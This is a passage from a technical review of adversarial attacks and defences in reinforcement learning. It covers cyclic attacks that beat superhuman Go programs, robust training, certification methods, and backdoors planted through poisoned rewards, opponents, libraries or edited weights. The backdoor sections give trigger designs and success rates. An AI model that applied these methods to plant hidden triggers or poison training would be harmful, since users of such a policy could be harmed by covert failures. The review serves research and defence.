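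Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without retraining, the computer attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both also superhuman. Those rates are low, but the attacker was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of theirs, and a player that loses to amateurs should win none. Human players adapted the idea and did better, beating Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. FineArt is closed-source, so an attack developed on a public program can defeat one whose code the attacker has never seen.

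### Three attempts to close the gap

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker no longer won, losing all 50 games against a network using only 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still using a cyclic attack.

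In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence on later networks and tested two other defences. The table shows how attackers trained specifically against each defended program performed. Two of the figures come from the project's summary, *Beyond the Board*.

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
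| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| The same, with a different attacker | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so these rates don't rank the defences.

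KataGo's developers defended it by training it on hand-made positions, and by the time of these attacks they had added more positions and more than doubled the training. The defence still failed against new cyclic attacks and a "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo plans to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move. The gift attack took 6% as much computing as KataGo's training and worked less well when KataGo searched more.

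The researchers alternated nine times between training KataGo against the attacker and training the attacker against the new KataGo. With a modest amount of search, each new version usually beat every attacker it had already met, but the final version still lost to new ones. One attacker, trained with under 5% of KataGo's compute and without seeing the intermediate versions, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page from the project, reports a win rate of only 4% for the same attacker when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The defence made this low-compute attack much less reliable but did not remove the weakness.

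KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used, or probably used, convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails when the group forms a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. But it lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original attacker, which had never played against it, and 78% to an attacker retrained to beat it.

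In all three cases, defending against a known attack took less computing than defending against the next one. In the repeated rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. Searches that need less computing would help, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID. It looks for varied game situations where a policy does badly, without training a new opponent each time.

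### Whether the weakness remains

Alternating convolutional and transformer layers has worked better than results for either type of network alone might suggest. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this design against the original cyclic attacker, playing 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The attacker beat a purely convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed one in 24%. However, both networks were small, and nobody trained a new attacker against the mixed one. The vision transformer in the earlier study also looked fairly safe until someone trained a new attacker against it.

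KataGo has changed a good deal since those tests. By September 2026, according to its training site, its developers had moved to transformer models and expected further gains from fixing problems in the models' training. Entries up to April in the site's update log list stronger networks but no test against cyclic attacks. Greater strength and the move to transformers are not good evidence that KataGo can now resist these attacks, because superhuman networks and a transformer have both failed against them before. Finding out would require training a new attacker against the current networks.

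### What self-play leaves out

A program that has spent years playing against a superhuman opponent can still miss something an amateur can see. In theory, idealised self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real self-play stops well short of that. The program's opponent has the same habits and blind spots as the program, so if neither side knows how to attack a ring, neither learns to defend one.

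The average score does not reveal this kind of weakness either. Suppose a program loses every game that involves a cyclic group, and that such groups appear in one self-play game in 10,000. Fixing the fault would raise its overall win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, so there is very little pressure to fix it. But an attacker who can bring about a cyclic group in almost every game will beat the program almost every time.

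KataGo's developer gives a similar explanation in the comments on *Beyond the Board*. Cyclic groups are rare in self-play but come in very many varieties, depending on the size of the ring, the spaces inside it and the condition of the groups around it. What the network learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over to them well enough. Any one attacker finds one or two varieties that work and gains nothing from finding more, which would explain why training against it leaves so many others that still work. The gift attack has a related cause. The rule about repeated positions almost never matters, and the network's predictions in gift-attack positions don't change when the rule does.

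Self-play may not fully explain the weakness. In the test by Ju and colleagues, the convolutional network that lost 70% of its games to the cyclic attacker had learned from a million human games, not self-play. Rings are presumably rare in human games too. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, and suggest training against a varied population of opponents or with methods that have worked in poker and Stratego. Either approach might find cyclic attacks on its own, but would face the same difficulty with any situation that none of the opponents creates.

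### What access to the victim's network adds

The attackers described so far learned without seeing the victim's internal activity. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, tested how much access to that activity helps an attacker. They trained attackers against 20 victims in a simulated football game. At each step, some attackers also received the victim's action probabilities and its estimate of future reward, some received activations from inside its network, and some received all three.

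The victim's action probabilities show the attacker what the victim is about to do, and its activations show how it represents the game. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the victim's estimate of its own prospects is roughly the attacker's with the sign reversed, so the attacker doesn't have to learn that estimate from scratch. Attackers that could see this information did as well after 5 million time steps as the black-box attackers did after 50 million, and they also performed better by the end of training.

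White-box access gave attackers less of an advantage in other experiments. In one that altered the internal activations of GPT-2, a small language model, to make it produce toxic text, white-box attackers learned faster than black-box ones but ended up about equally successful. In a simulated running task, training a policy against a white-box attacker made it no more robust than training it against a black-box one.

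Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors may need white-box access, since a black-box search of the same length can miss faults. They add that developers, unlike most attackers, have this access by default, so the method should favour defence. The football result supports both points, but only for one game and one kind of agent. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that generate sequences of game moves. One of its attackers uses a probe, a small model that reads the board position from the main model's activations. The attacker picks the legal move that makes the probe's reading most wrong.

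### From games to traffic and markets

Losing to a weak player is plainly a fault in a zero-sum game, but the equivalent on a road may not be. Drivers and pedestrians mostly share an interest in avoiding a crash, and a good driving policy gives way. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because even the best policy may be exploitable in a cooperative setting. People can and do obstruct robotaxis that always stop for them, but a robotaxi that didn't stop would be worse. A better test for a car is whether an opponent can make its policy commit a serious blunder that a human would not, which is one of the standards Tseng and colleagues used in Go.

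The attack doesn't require a zero-sum game, because an attacker can always choose to be rewarded for the victim's losses. The practical obstacles are greater outside simulation. The robot attackers practised for 20 million time steps at no risk, while a driver who practised on real cars would risk their own life and a trader would lose money on every failed attempt. Both would need a good simulator and a copy of the policy, or an attack that transfers from a similar one. Unlike a Go program, which has to keep playing, a car can also slow down or stop when a situation looks strange.

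Markets are closer to the games in that one trader's gain over a short period is often another's loss. An attacker can place orders that appear in a trading policy's data feed, but can't change anyone else's orders, so it controls only part of what the policy observes. It also has to earn more from the victim's mistakes than the orders cost.

Policies outside Go could be more or less vulnerable to these attacks. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and a driving policy trained on recorded traffic has at least encountered road users other than itself. But Go should be easier to defend in other respects, because it allows only a few hundred moves per turn and learning to resist attacks need not make a program worse at ordinary play. If robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, it is unlikely to emerge on the road without deliberate effort. The win rates from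 these games shouldn't be applied to cars or trading systems, but those systems could also have hidden weaknesses. Thousands of people had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the ring until they trained a program to look for a way to win.

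## Training and certifying policies to withstand attack

Retraining KataGo against each known attack left it open to the next one. Defending against altered observations is easier in one respect. The attacker can change each observation only within the budget ε, so a developer can try to prepare for every permitted change. In their 2024 survey, Schott and colleagues describe robust training as a min-max problem, which in terms of return is

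max_π min_ν E[return of π when ν alters its observations],

where ν is any attacker that stays within the budget. Solving it exactly would mean training the strongest attacker afresh after every small change to the policy. Practical methods use something cheaper in place of that attacker.

### Smoothness penalties

Smoothness training builds on the earlier bound that ties lost return to changes in the policy's action probabilities. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

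κ × average over s of max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} D(π(· | s), π(· | s + δ)).

D measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. Training repeats three steps:

1. Take a batch of states that the policy has visited.
2. For each state, search for the permitted change δ that alters the action probabilities most.
3. Adjust the policy's weights to raise the return and reduce that difference.

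Suppose the delivery robot brakes with probability 0.9 on the true camera frame and 0.6 on the worst permitted one. If D is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, the unweighted penalty for this frame is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23.

Zhang and colleagues introduced this method, called SA, in a 2020 paper. Step 2 can use a gradient search, which may miss the worst change. It can instead calculate bounds that cover all permitted changes but may overstate their effect. A related method, RADIAL, builds its penalty from such bounds.

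The threat model assumes an attacker who can alter every observation by up to ε. A low penalty during training doesn't guarantee a good return against that attacker, because the policy may later reach states where its actions are less stable. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a similar bound that uses the KL divergence. To use either bound as a guarantee, the developer would have to limit the change in action probabilities in every state the policy might reach.

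### Training against a learned attacker

A smoothness penalty considers one observation at a time, so it can miss an attack that steers the robot towards danger over several steps. Alternating training, or ATLA, uses an attacker that can learn such plans:

1. Freeze the policy and train an attacker, by reinforcement learning, to lower its return.
2. Freeze the attacker and train the policy on the observations that the attacker produces.
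3. Repeat.

Zhang and colleagues introduced ATLA in 2021, and a later version uses the director and actor described earlier. The method gives no guarantee against attackers it did not train against. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) report in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* that it is also computationally demanding and can be unstable.

Simpler forms of adversarial training expose the policy to deliberately altered observations as it learns. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) proposes this for policies that regulate voltage on power grids, where cyberattacks and measurement errors can corrupt the readings.

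### Estimating the worst-case return

A method called WocaR dispenses with the attacker and trains a second Q-network to estimate the return under the worst attack. Its update is

Q_worst(s, a) ← r + γ min_{a′ ∈ A(s′)} Q_worst(s′, a′),

where A(s′) contains every action that some permitted observation of s′ would trigger. The policy learns to raise this estimate as well as its ordinary return. WocaR also uses a smoothness penalty, with more weight on states where the choice of action matters.

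At the junction described earlier, the right turn led to a canal path where one wrong action scored −50. If an attacker could trigger that action, the worst-case estimate for turning right would be close to −50, and the robot would learn to go straight. The estimate comes from a neural network and may be wrong, so it is not a guarantee either.

Another approach applies worst-case reasoning when the policy acts. The agent tracks every state it could be in, given its observations and actions so far, and picks the action with the best worst-case value across those states. Venkatesh and colleagues tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with a goal worth 10, a bomb worth −10 and a penalty of 1 per step. They trained 500 agents, tested each one against 21 learned attackers and with no attack, and scored it by its lowest average return. Switching from the ordinary rule for choosing actions to the worst-case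 rule, without changing the learned Q-values, raised that score for 89.6% of agents. Worst-case training without the worst-case rule gave little protection.

The rule performed very badly without an attack, with a median return of −788 compared with 7.38 for undefended agents. On average the agent could not narrow its position to fewer than three or four cells, and some of those were often next to the bomb. In 70% of episodes it was still wandering at the 1,000-step limit. On a continuous version of the grid with a smaller budget, the same rule lowered returns only slightly without an attack, averaging 3.67 compared with 4.08 for undefended agents. Under a search attack designed for each agent, it averaged 1.98, compared with −20.75 for undefended agents.

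### Certificates from added noise

*Randomised smoothing* can provide a *certificate*, a proved limit on the effect of every attack within a budget. To certify a single decision, the defender makes many copies of the observation, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and takes the action that the policy chooses most often. Suppose the most common action wins a share p₁ of the copies and the runner-up p₂. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, prove that the winner stays the same as long as the change to the observation has Euclidean length below

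R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is 0.128. Spread evenly over the 28,224 inputs of an Atari policy, that allows a change of 0.00076 per input, about a fifth of one brightness step.

An attack can change some actions without doing much harm, so a certificate for the whole episode is often more useful. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add fresh noise to every observation and play many episodes. If the return reaches some target with probability at least p when nobody attacks, then under attack it does so with probability at least

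Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

B is the attacker's budget for the whole episode, measured as the square root of the sum of the squares of all the attacker's changes. For p = 0.95, the bound is 74% when B = σ and 36% when B = 2σ. Applying the formula to every possible target gives a lower bound on the average return.

The proof works because the noise blurs the difference between true and altered observations, so an outcome that is common with one can't be very rare with the other. In reinforcement learning, an attacker can also adapt to what happened earlier in the episode. Kumar and colleagues proved that adapting never does more harm than the worst case in which the attacker uses its whole budget on one number in the first observation. The certificate therefore covers attackers who know the policy, the defence and all the earlier noise. They must not know the noise about to be added, so the defender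 has to add it after the attacker's last chance to interfere. The developer estimates p from a sample of episodes (10,000 in this case, for 95% confidence), and the result applies only if the deployed environment behaves like the one used for those episodes.

Long episodes weaken the guarantee. An attacker who makes a change of length ε at each of H steps uses a total budget of ε√H, or 10ε over 100 steps and 100ε over 10,000. Kumar and colleagues found that their certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong, so they certified play up to the first point, typically about 100 steps. In this shortened game and in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the smoothed policy's guaranteed return was higher than an undefended policy's return under an actual attack.

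Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, trained policies to avoid variable returns as well as low ones. Some risk aversion generally raised the certified lower bound on their return, especially for large attack budgets, but too much made the policies overcautious and lowered it. Their calculation assumes that the attacker alters only the initial state.

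A certificate can also be wrong if its inputs are wrong. An earlier method, CROP, averages Q-values, so unlike vote counting it needs the range of values the network can produce. In an example from Sun, Gao and Weng, the certified radius is 0.007 if the range is −10 to 10 and 0.086 if it is −3.5 to 3.5. CROP estimates the range from sampled episodes, and a sample that misses the extremes makes the policy look safer than it is.

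Even a correct certificate covers only its own threat model, which here leaves out the printed sticker and the greased ramp. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

### Attackers who know the defence

A policy's worst-case return under attack is at least its certified return and at most its return under the strongest known attack. But a standard attack may fail only because the defence disrupts the attack's calculations, and an attacker who knows about the defence can allow for that.

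Sun, Gao and Weng tested their own defence, S-DQN, against an attack adapted to it. S-DQN adds noise to the image, cleans it with a trained denoiser and chooses an action by vote. The adapted attack adds the same noise while it searches for a damaging change. In the Atari game Freeway, with ε = 0.05, S-DQN scored 34.0 without an attack, 32.0 under an ordinary gradient attack and 6.6 under the adapted one. The corresponding scores in Road Runner were 47,480, 17,740 and 0. Adapting the attack made little difference in Pong or against a version of the defence built on PPO.

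On the 5 × 5 grid, Venkatesh and colleagues first used attackers that could not see the agent's set of possible states. The worst-case agent averaged −159 against attackers trained on it, while undefended agents averaged −612 against attackers trained on them. When the attackers could see the set, the worst-case agent's average fell to −435, reducing its advantage over undefended agents from 453 points to 177.

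Testing a defence by attacking the quantity it was trained to control is also misleading. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested a Walker robot trained with a smoothness penalty, using an attack that maximises the change in action probabilities, which the penalty limits. The robot scored 4,833 under this attack and 4,875 without one, but only 997 under the director-and-actor attack.

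### How the defences compare

Li, Lv and colleagues trained 17 policies with each method on the four simulated robots from the earlier attack experiments and reported the median performers. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under six attacks.

| Robot | No defence (PPO) | Smoothness penalty (SA) | Bound-based penalty (RADIAL) | Worst-case estimate (WocaR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
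| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,254 / 993 | 3,629 / 1,171 |
| Walker | 4,662 / 336 | 4,875 / 997 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,226 / 1,064 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,723 / 2,270 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 4,358 / 2,364 | 4,069 / 1,830 |

Every defence helped under attack, but none came close to restoring the original return. No method was best on all four robots, and returns varied so much between episodes that small differences mean little. SA raised the clean return on Hopper and Walker, so robust training did not always lower it.

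Sun, Gao and Weng compared more methods on Hopper and Walker, rescaling and averaging the returns. Undefended PPO scored 0.87 without an attack and 0.13 under the worst of four attacks. Alternating training, a compute-intensive method, did only slightly better under attack, scoring 0.83 and 0.18. Smoothing the policy during training and adding a smoothness penalty gave the best result under attack, with scores of 0.84 and 0.60. Adding noise only after training did not help. In Atari games, it lowered an undefended DQN policy's score without an attack from 1.00 to 0.42, and the policy still scored zero under attack.

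Filters that clean up observations use fewer resources because they need no retraining. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested such filters in 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, using a lunar lander and a simulated motorway. The table shows how agents trained with the SAC algorithm scored under a ten-step gradient attack. Scores are averaged over attack budgets from 0 to 0.05, and 1 is the return with neither attack nor filter.

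| Filter | Lunar lander | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.590 | 1.004 |
| Mean of the last three observations | 0.752 | 0.530 |
| Median of the last five | 0.656 | 0.546 |
| Added Gaussian noise | 0.556 | 1.003 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.346 | 0.979 |
| Clipping outliers | −0.846 | 0.302 |
| Replacing suspicious observations | −0.634 | 0.170 |

Mohan and colleagues conclude that averaging recent observations performs consistently well, but it nearly halved the return of a motorway agent that the attack had not harmed. A filter can delay or distort information that the policy needs. Another motorway agent, trained with PPO, scored exactly 1.000 in every test. Its actions may have depended little on its observations, which would make it immune to these attacks without making it a good driver.

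The attacks in this benchmark target only the policy, so the scores measure how well the filters work against an attacker who doesn't know about them. A better-informed attacker could do more damage.

### What robustness costs

In the three-state example described earlier, the attacker could disguise any state as any other, and the policy that was best without an attack earned nothing under one. Li, Lv and colleagues consider attackers who may alter an observation only in ways that leave the best action unchanged. Such an attacker could blur a red light but not make it look green. Under this restriction, a policy exists that is best both with and without an attack, so in principle a policy can be robust without performing worse when there is no attack.

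In practice, it had a large downside. The researchers compared ordinary PPO with training against an approximation of the strongest attacker. They also tested their own method, BARPO, which trains against a weaker attacker and mixes in some ordinary training. The cells again give the return without an attack and the lowest return under six attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Strongest attacker | BARPO |
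|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest attacker reduced the clean return, the score without an attack, by 32% to 72%. Li, Lv and colleagues attribute this to the way training searches for a policy, moving in small steps and continuing only while the score improves. For example, a cautious policy might score 60 without an attack and 55 under one, while a better policy scores 100 and 90. To get from the first to the second, training has to pass through a fragile policy that scores 80 and 20. Ordinary training gets through because the score without an attack rises from 60 to 80 to 100. Training against the strongest attacker stops at the cautious policy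 because the score under attack would have to fall from 55 to 20 before reaching 90. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of starting policies got stuck at a poor solution in this way.

BARPO's attacker maximises the change in the policy's action probabilities instead of minimising its return. Even without the ordinary training mixed in, switching to this attacker raised the clean return by 75–156% and the worst return under attack by 4–209%. Since a weaker attacker improved both, robustness did not require such low clean returns, and much of the loss came from the training procedure rather than the tasks. BARPO's clean return was still 4% below ordinary PPO's on HalfCheetah and 7% below on Ant, and its policies lost between 34% and 64% of their return under the worst attack.

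### Attacks that leave the task solvable

Training can also fail because the attacker makes the task impossible. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from badly corrupted observations in open country, but the same corruption on the bridge makes a fall almost certain, however well the agent has trained. The agent should learn to take another route if there is one, but if there isn't, it learns nothing useful from falling every time.

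They therefore limit the attack according to how much return it leaves within reach. An attack is α-reward-preserving if, for every state and action, the best policy adapted to that attack can still achieve

Q ≥ Q_worst + α (Q_clean − Q_worst),

where Q_clean is the best return without an attack and Q_worst is the best return under the strongest one. Suppose crossing the bridge is worth 10 without an attack and 0 under the strongest. With α = 0.6, the attack must leave at least 6 within reach. Setting α to 1 requires the full clean return to remain achievable, while 0 allows the strongest attack.

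The value of α also affects which routes the agent learns to prefer. As an approximation, the agent prefers a safer route if the gain in worst-case return is more than α/(1 − α) times the loss in ordinary return. At α = 0.6, a detour that lowers ordinary return by 2 points must raise worst-case return by more than 3.

Nobody can compute these best policies for a complex task, so the practical method relies on estimates. A gradient attack determines the direction of each change, and a network predicts the return for each size of change. The method finds the largest size that should preserve enough return, then samples sizes around it. The network's predictions are for a slightly older copy of the policy instead of the best one, so the training attacks only approximately satisfy the definition.

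The researchers tested the method on HalfCheetah, starting from a trained policy. Policies trained against attacks of one fixed size did well mainly at that size, while training against random sizes gave broader protection. Training with α = 0.6 did better than both at every attack size tested, and it also gave a higher return without an attack. The evidence comes from one simulated robot, with three training runs per setting. The main results use the same gradient attack for training and testing, although other attacks showed the same pattern. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the finished policy would be a harder test.

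## Backdoors planted during training

The defences in the previous section assume that whoever trains the policy controls the training process. An attacker who can interfere with that process can plant a backdoor that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears, such as a small white square in the corner of a camera image or a particular move by an opponent.

The attacker has two aims. The policy must misbehave reliably when the trigger appears, and the rest of the time it must perform as well as a normal policy, so that nobody has a reason to reject it. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, express these aims formally. Let δ(s) be state s with the trigger added, a⁺ the action the attacker wants, π⁺ the backdoored policy and π a policy trained without interference. The attacker tries to bring

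E[π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s))]

as close as possible to 1, and

E[ |V_π⁺(s) − V_π(s)| ]

as close as possible to 0, where V is the expected return from state s when no trigger appears.

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), an early demonstration, adds the condition that a normally trained policy should perform about equally well with and without the trigger. Otherwise the attacker may only have found a weakness that the policy would have had anyway, like those exploited by the observation attacks described earlier.

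### Why a few altered rewards are enough

Suppose that at every step the delivery robot has a good action worth 10 and a bad one worth 8, counting all later rewards. During training, the attacker adds a white square to the camera image on 0.5% of steps. On those steps only, the attacker adds a bonus of 2.1 to the reward whenever the robot takes the bad action.

When the square is present, the bad action now seems to be worth 10.1 and the good one 10, so training favours the bad action. The values without the square are still 8 for the bad action and 10 for the good one. The network can learn both behaviours because the square distinguishes the two situations.

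Once the robot has learned the backdoor, it loses 2 points on 0.5% of training steps, so its true average falls only from 10 to 9.99. The recorded average doesn't fall, because the bonus makes up for the loss. After training, the robot averages exactly 10 in tests without the square.

Real tasks are harder for the attacker because the gap between the good and bad actions varies. If the bad action sends the robot into the canal, the gap might be 60, and a bonus of 2.1 would be too small to matter. A bonus of 61 on every triggered step would be large enough, but the robot might then delay finishing its task to collect more bonuses, which would hurt its ordinary performance. Rathbun and colleagues used two small decision problems to prove that fixed rewards can fail in either way, however large the rewards and however many steps the attacker alters.

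### Poisoning without a trigger

Many attacks on training have no trigger. In ordinary *reward poisoning*, the attacker alters the rewards so that the agent learns a bad policy for all situations. In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Rakhsha and Radanovic also let the attacker change how the environment responds to actions. They found that under mild conditions such an attacker can easily teach the agent any policy. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a common form of reward poisoning in which the attacker looks for the smallest change to the reward function that makes the chosen policy the only optimal one.

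In the robot example, the attacker could add the bonus of 2.1 to the reward for the bad action on every step. The robot would then always take the bad action, and its true average reward would fall from 10 to 8, a loss 200 times as large as the one the backdoor causes in training. An ordinary test would reveal this if the tester measured the true reward. A tester who relied on the tampered reward would record an average of 10.1 and might conclude that the robot had improved.

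*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that an attack is much less efficient if its reward changes depend only on the current state and action. Backdoor attacks have a similar limitation when they use fixed rewards.

### Image triggers with fixed and adapted rewards

Kiourti and colleagues attacked policies for six Atari games, using a 3 × 3 block of pixels in the top left corner of the screen as the trigger. On triggered training steps, they fixed the reward at +1 for the attacker's chosen action and −1 for any other, which kept it within the normal range. Altering 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough to make the finished policies take the chosen action 99–100% of the time when the trigger was present.

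In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the backdoored policy lost a life after an average of 24 triggered states, about the time between one bounce and the next. A normal policy with the same square on its screen lasted 723 states, so the square itself did no harm.

In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker could change the agent's observations, rewards and actions, as a company hired to train the agent could. In the weaker version, the attacker could change only the observations and rewards, as the supplier of a tampered simulator could. The weaker attack worked almost as well, and the Breakout policy it produced lost a life after 26 triggered states.

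SleeperNets, the attack from Rathbun and colleagues, adapts the rewards after each episode ends, using the full record to estimate the value of the later steps. It sets the rewards so that the return from a triggered step depends only on whether the robot takes a⁺. It also adjusts the reward on the preceding step so that reaching a triggered state has the same value as reaching that state without the trigger. The robot therefore gains nothing by delaying. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy under these rewards always takes a⁺ when triggered and is also a best policy for the ordinary task. The proof assumes that the trigger never appears naturally and that the attacker knows the true values instead of estimating them.

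The test compared SleeperNets with versions of TrojDRL and of BadRL, which targets the states where the bad action does the most harm. Neither rival was allowed to change the agent's actions during training. Each cell gives the trigger's success rate, then the return without the trigger as a share of a normal policy's return.

| Task | SleeperNets | TrojDRL version | BadRL version |
|---|---|---|---|
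| Merging on a highway | 100% / 99.0% | 57.2% / 91.4% | 0.2% / 100% |
| Driving around hazards | 100% / 96.5% | 86.7% / 81.3% | 70.6% / 83.6% |
| Trading bitcoin | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 100% | 38.8% / 100% |
| Car racing | 100% / 97.0% | 73.0% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 98.1% |
| Breakout | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 97.7% | 99.3% / 84.4% |
| Qbert | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 47.2% / 100% |

The fixed-reward attacks failed in both ways the theory predicts. On the highway, the BadRL version left the return intact, but its trigger almost never worked. In car racing, the TrojDRL version cut the return to about a quarter of normal, which any developer would notice.

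SleeperNets requires access to the machine that runs the training. It may also need very large reward changes in some tasks, so a developer who checks the rewards for outliers might catch it.

Success rates also vary with who runs the experiment. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, reran TrojDRL on Breakout and got the attacker's chosen action only 26.9% of the time. Breakout has four actions, so random play would do about as well. Their rates for the other five games ranged from 27% to 100%.

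### Another player's moves as the trigger

An attacker who uses a pixel trigger needs access to the victim's training and, after deployment, to its camera feed. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for the camera feed by using an opponent's behaviour as the trigger. The attacker builds a weakness into the victim during training, rather than exploiting an existing one as an adversarial policy does. The paper used simulated contests like those in Gleave and colleagues' work, including the running and sumo games.

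The backdoor's trigger was an opponent standing still for a while. The attack used two policies, one trained to win and the other to lose as fast as possible. A network with memory then learned to imitate a mix of normal games and games in which the losing policy took over after the opponent paused. It has to lose quickly because its memory of the pause fades.

| Game | Wins, no trigger | Wins, trigger | Losses, no trigger | Losses, trigger |
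|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race between four-legged robots | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Race between humanoids | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| Runner against blocker | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

The victim's win rate fell by 17 to 37 percentage points. In the humanoid race, the victim lost less often too, because 69% of the triggered games were draws. The backdoor was not perfectly hidden in sumo, where the backdoored policy won 28.1% of games without the trigger, compared with 35.5% for a normal policy.

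This attack requires extensive access, since the attacker trains the entire policy and the customer receives only the finished policy. Further training on normal games raised the win rate when the trigger was present by 7 to 15 points in three of the contests and lowered it by 5 points in the humanoid race.

*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker far less control over training. Developers often train a policy against downloaded opponents, and in this attack the attacker supplies only one of these opponents. It plays normally most of the time but occasionally pauses for four steps. If the learner responds with the behaviour the attacker wants, the opponent plays badly for a while and lets the learner score. Every move is legal and every reward is genuine, so the developer's logs contain no altered numbers.

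The researchers tested this on three two-player Atari games, with two training algorithms and two types of network. At a pause rate of 3%, the trigger worked between 31% and 91% of the time. The paper's headline figure of over 90% comes from only one of the 12 combinations, a Boxing policy with memory. That policy's average return fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when an opponent used 30% of its steps for the trigger. Policies without memory were harder to attack in every game, probably because the reward comes some time after the behaviour that earns it.

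The attack also sometimes lowered a policy's score when nobody used the trigger, which could give it away. A Pong policy without memory averaged 18.9 after training with an honest opponent and 15.3 after training with the malicious one. A developer who had trained only one policy might not realise that it should have scored higher. The backdoor was difficult to remove. In one game, 128,000 more steps of training against normal opponents lowered the trigger's success rate only from 83% to 70%.

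### Tampered data, libraries and weights

In offline reinforcement learning, an attacker can hide a backdoor in the dataset of recorded decisions, as *BAFFLE* (2022) does. According to *UBA-ORL* (2026), BAFFLE adds a trigger to some of the observations, replaces the recorded actions with those of a poor policy and raises the recorded rewards. The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the developer will use. *UBA-ORL* also lists a newer attack, Daze, that tampers with the simulator but not the rewards.

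Vyas and colleagues' TrojanentRL attack puts the backdoor in a software component. It replaces the rollout buffer, the part of a training library that stores recent experience, with a version that alters observations and rewards. Retraining the policy from scratch with the same library doesn't help, because the new policy acquires the backdoor too. In tests on six Atari games, the trigger worked 97–100% of the time in three games and 23–31% in the other three. TrojDRL had similar results in the same tests.

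InfrectroRL is a backdoor attack that needs no access to the policy's training or training data. The attacker edits some of a finished policy's weights to create a path through the network that stays inactive on ordinary images but overrides the other signals when the trigger appears. This takes minutes of computing. In six Atari games, the trigger worked 99–100% of the time, and the return fell by 73–100%. Without the trigger, the edited policies kept at least 94% of the normal return in four games, but only 85% in Qbert and 87% in Seaquest. A buyer who knew the original policy's scores could notice the losses in those two games.

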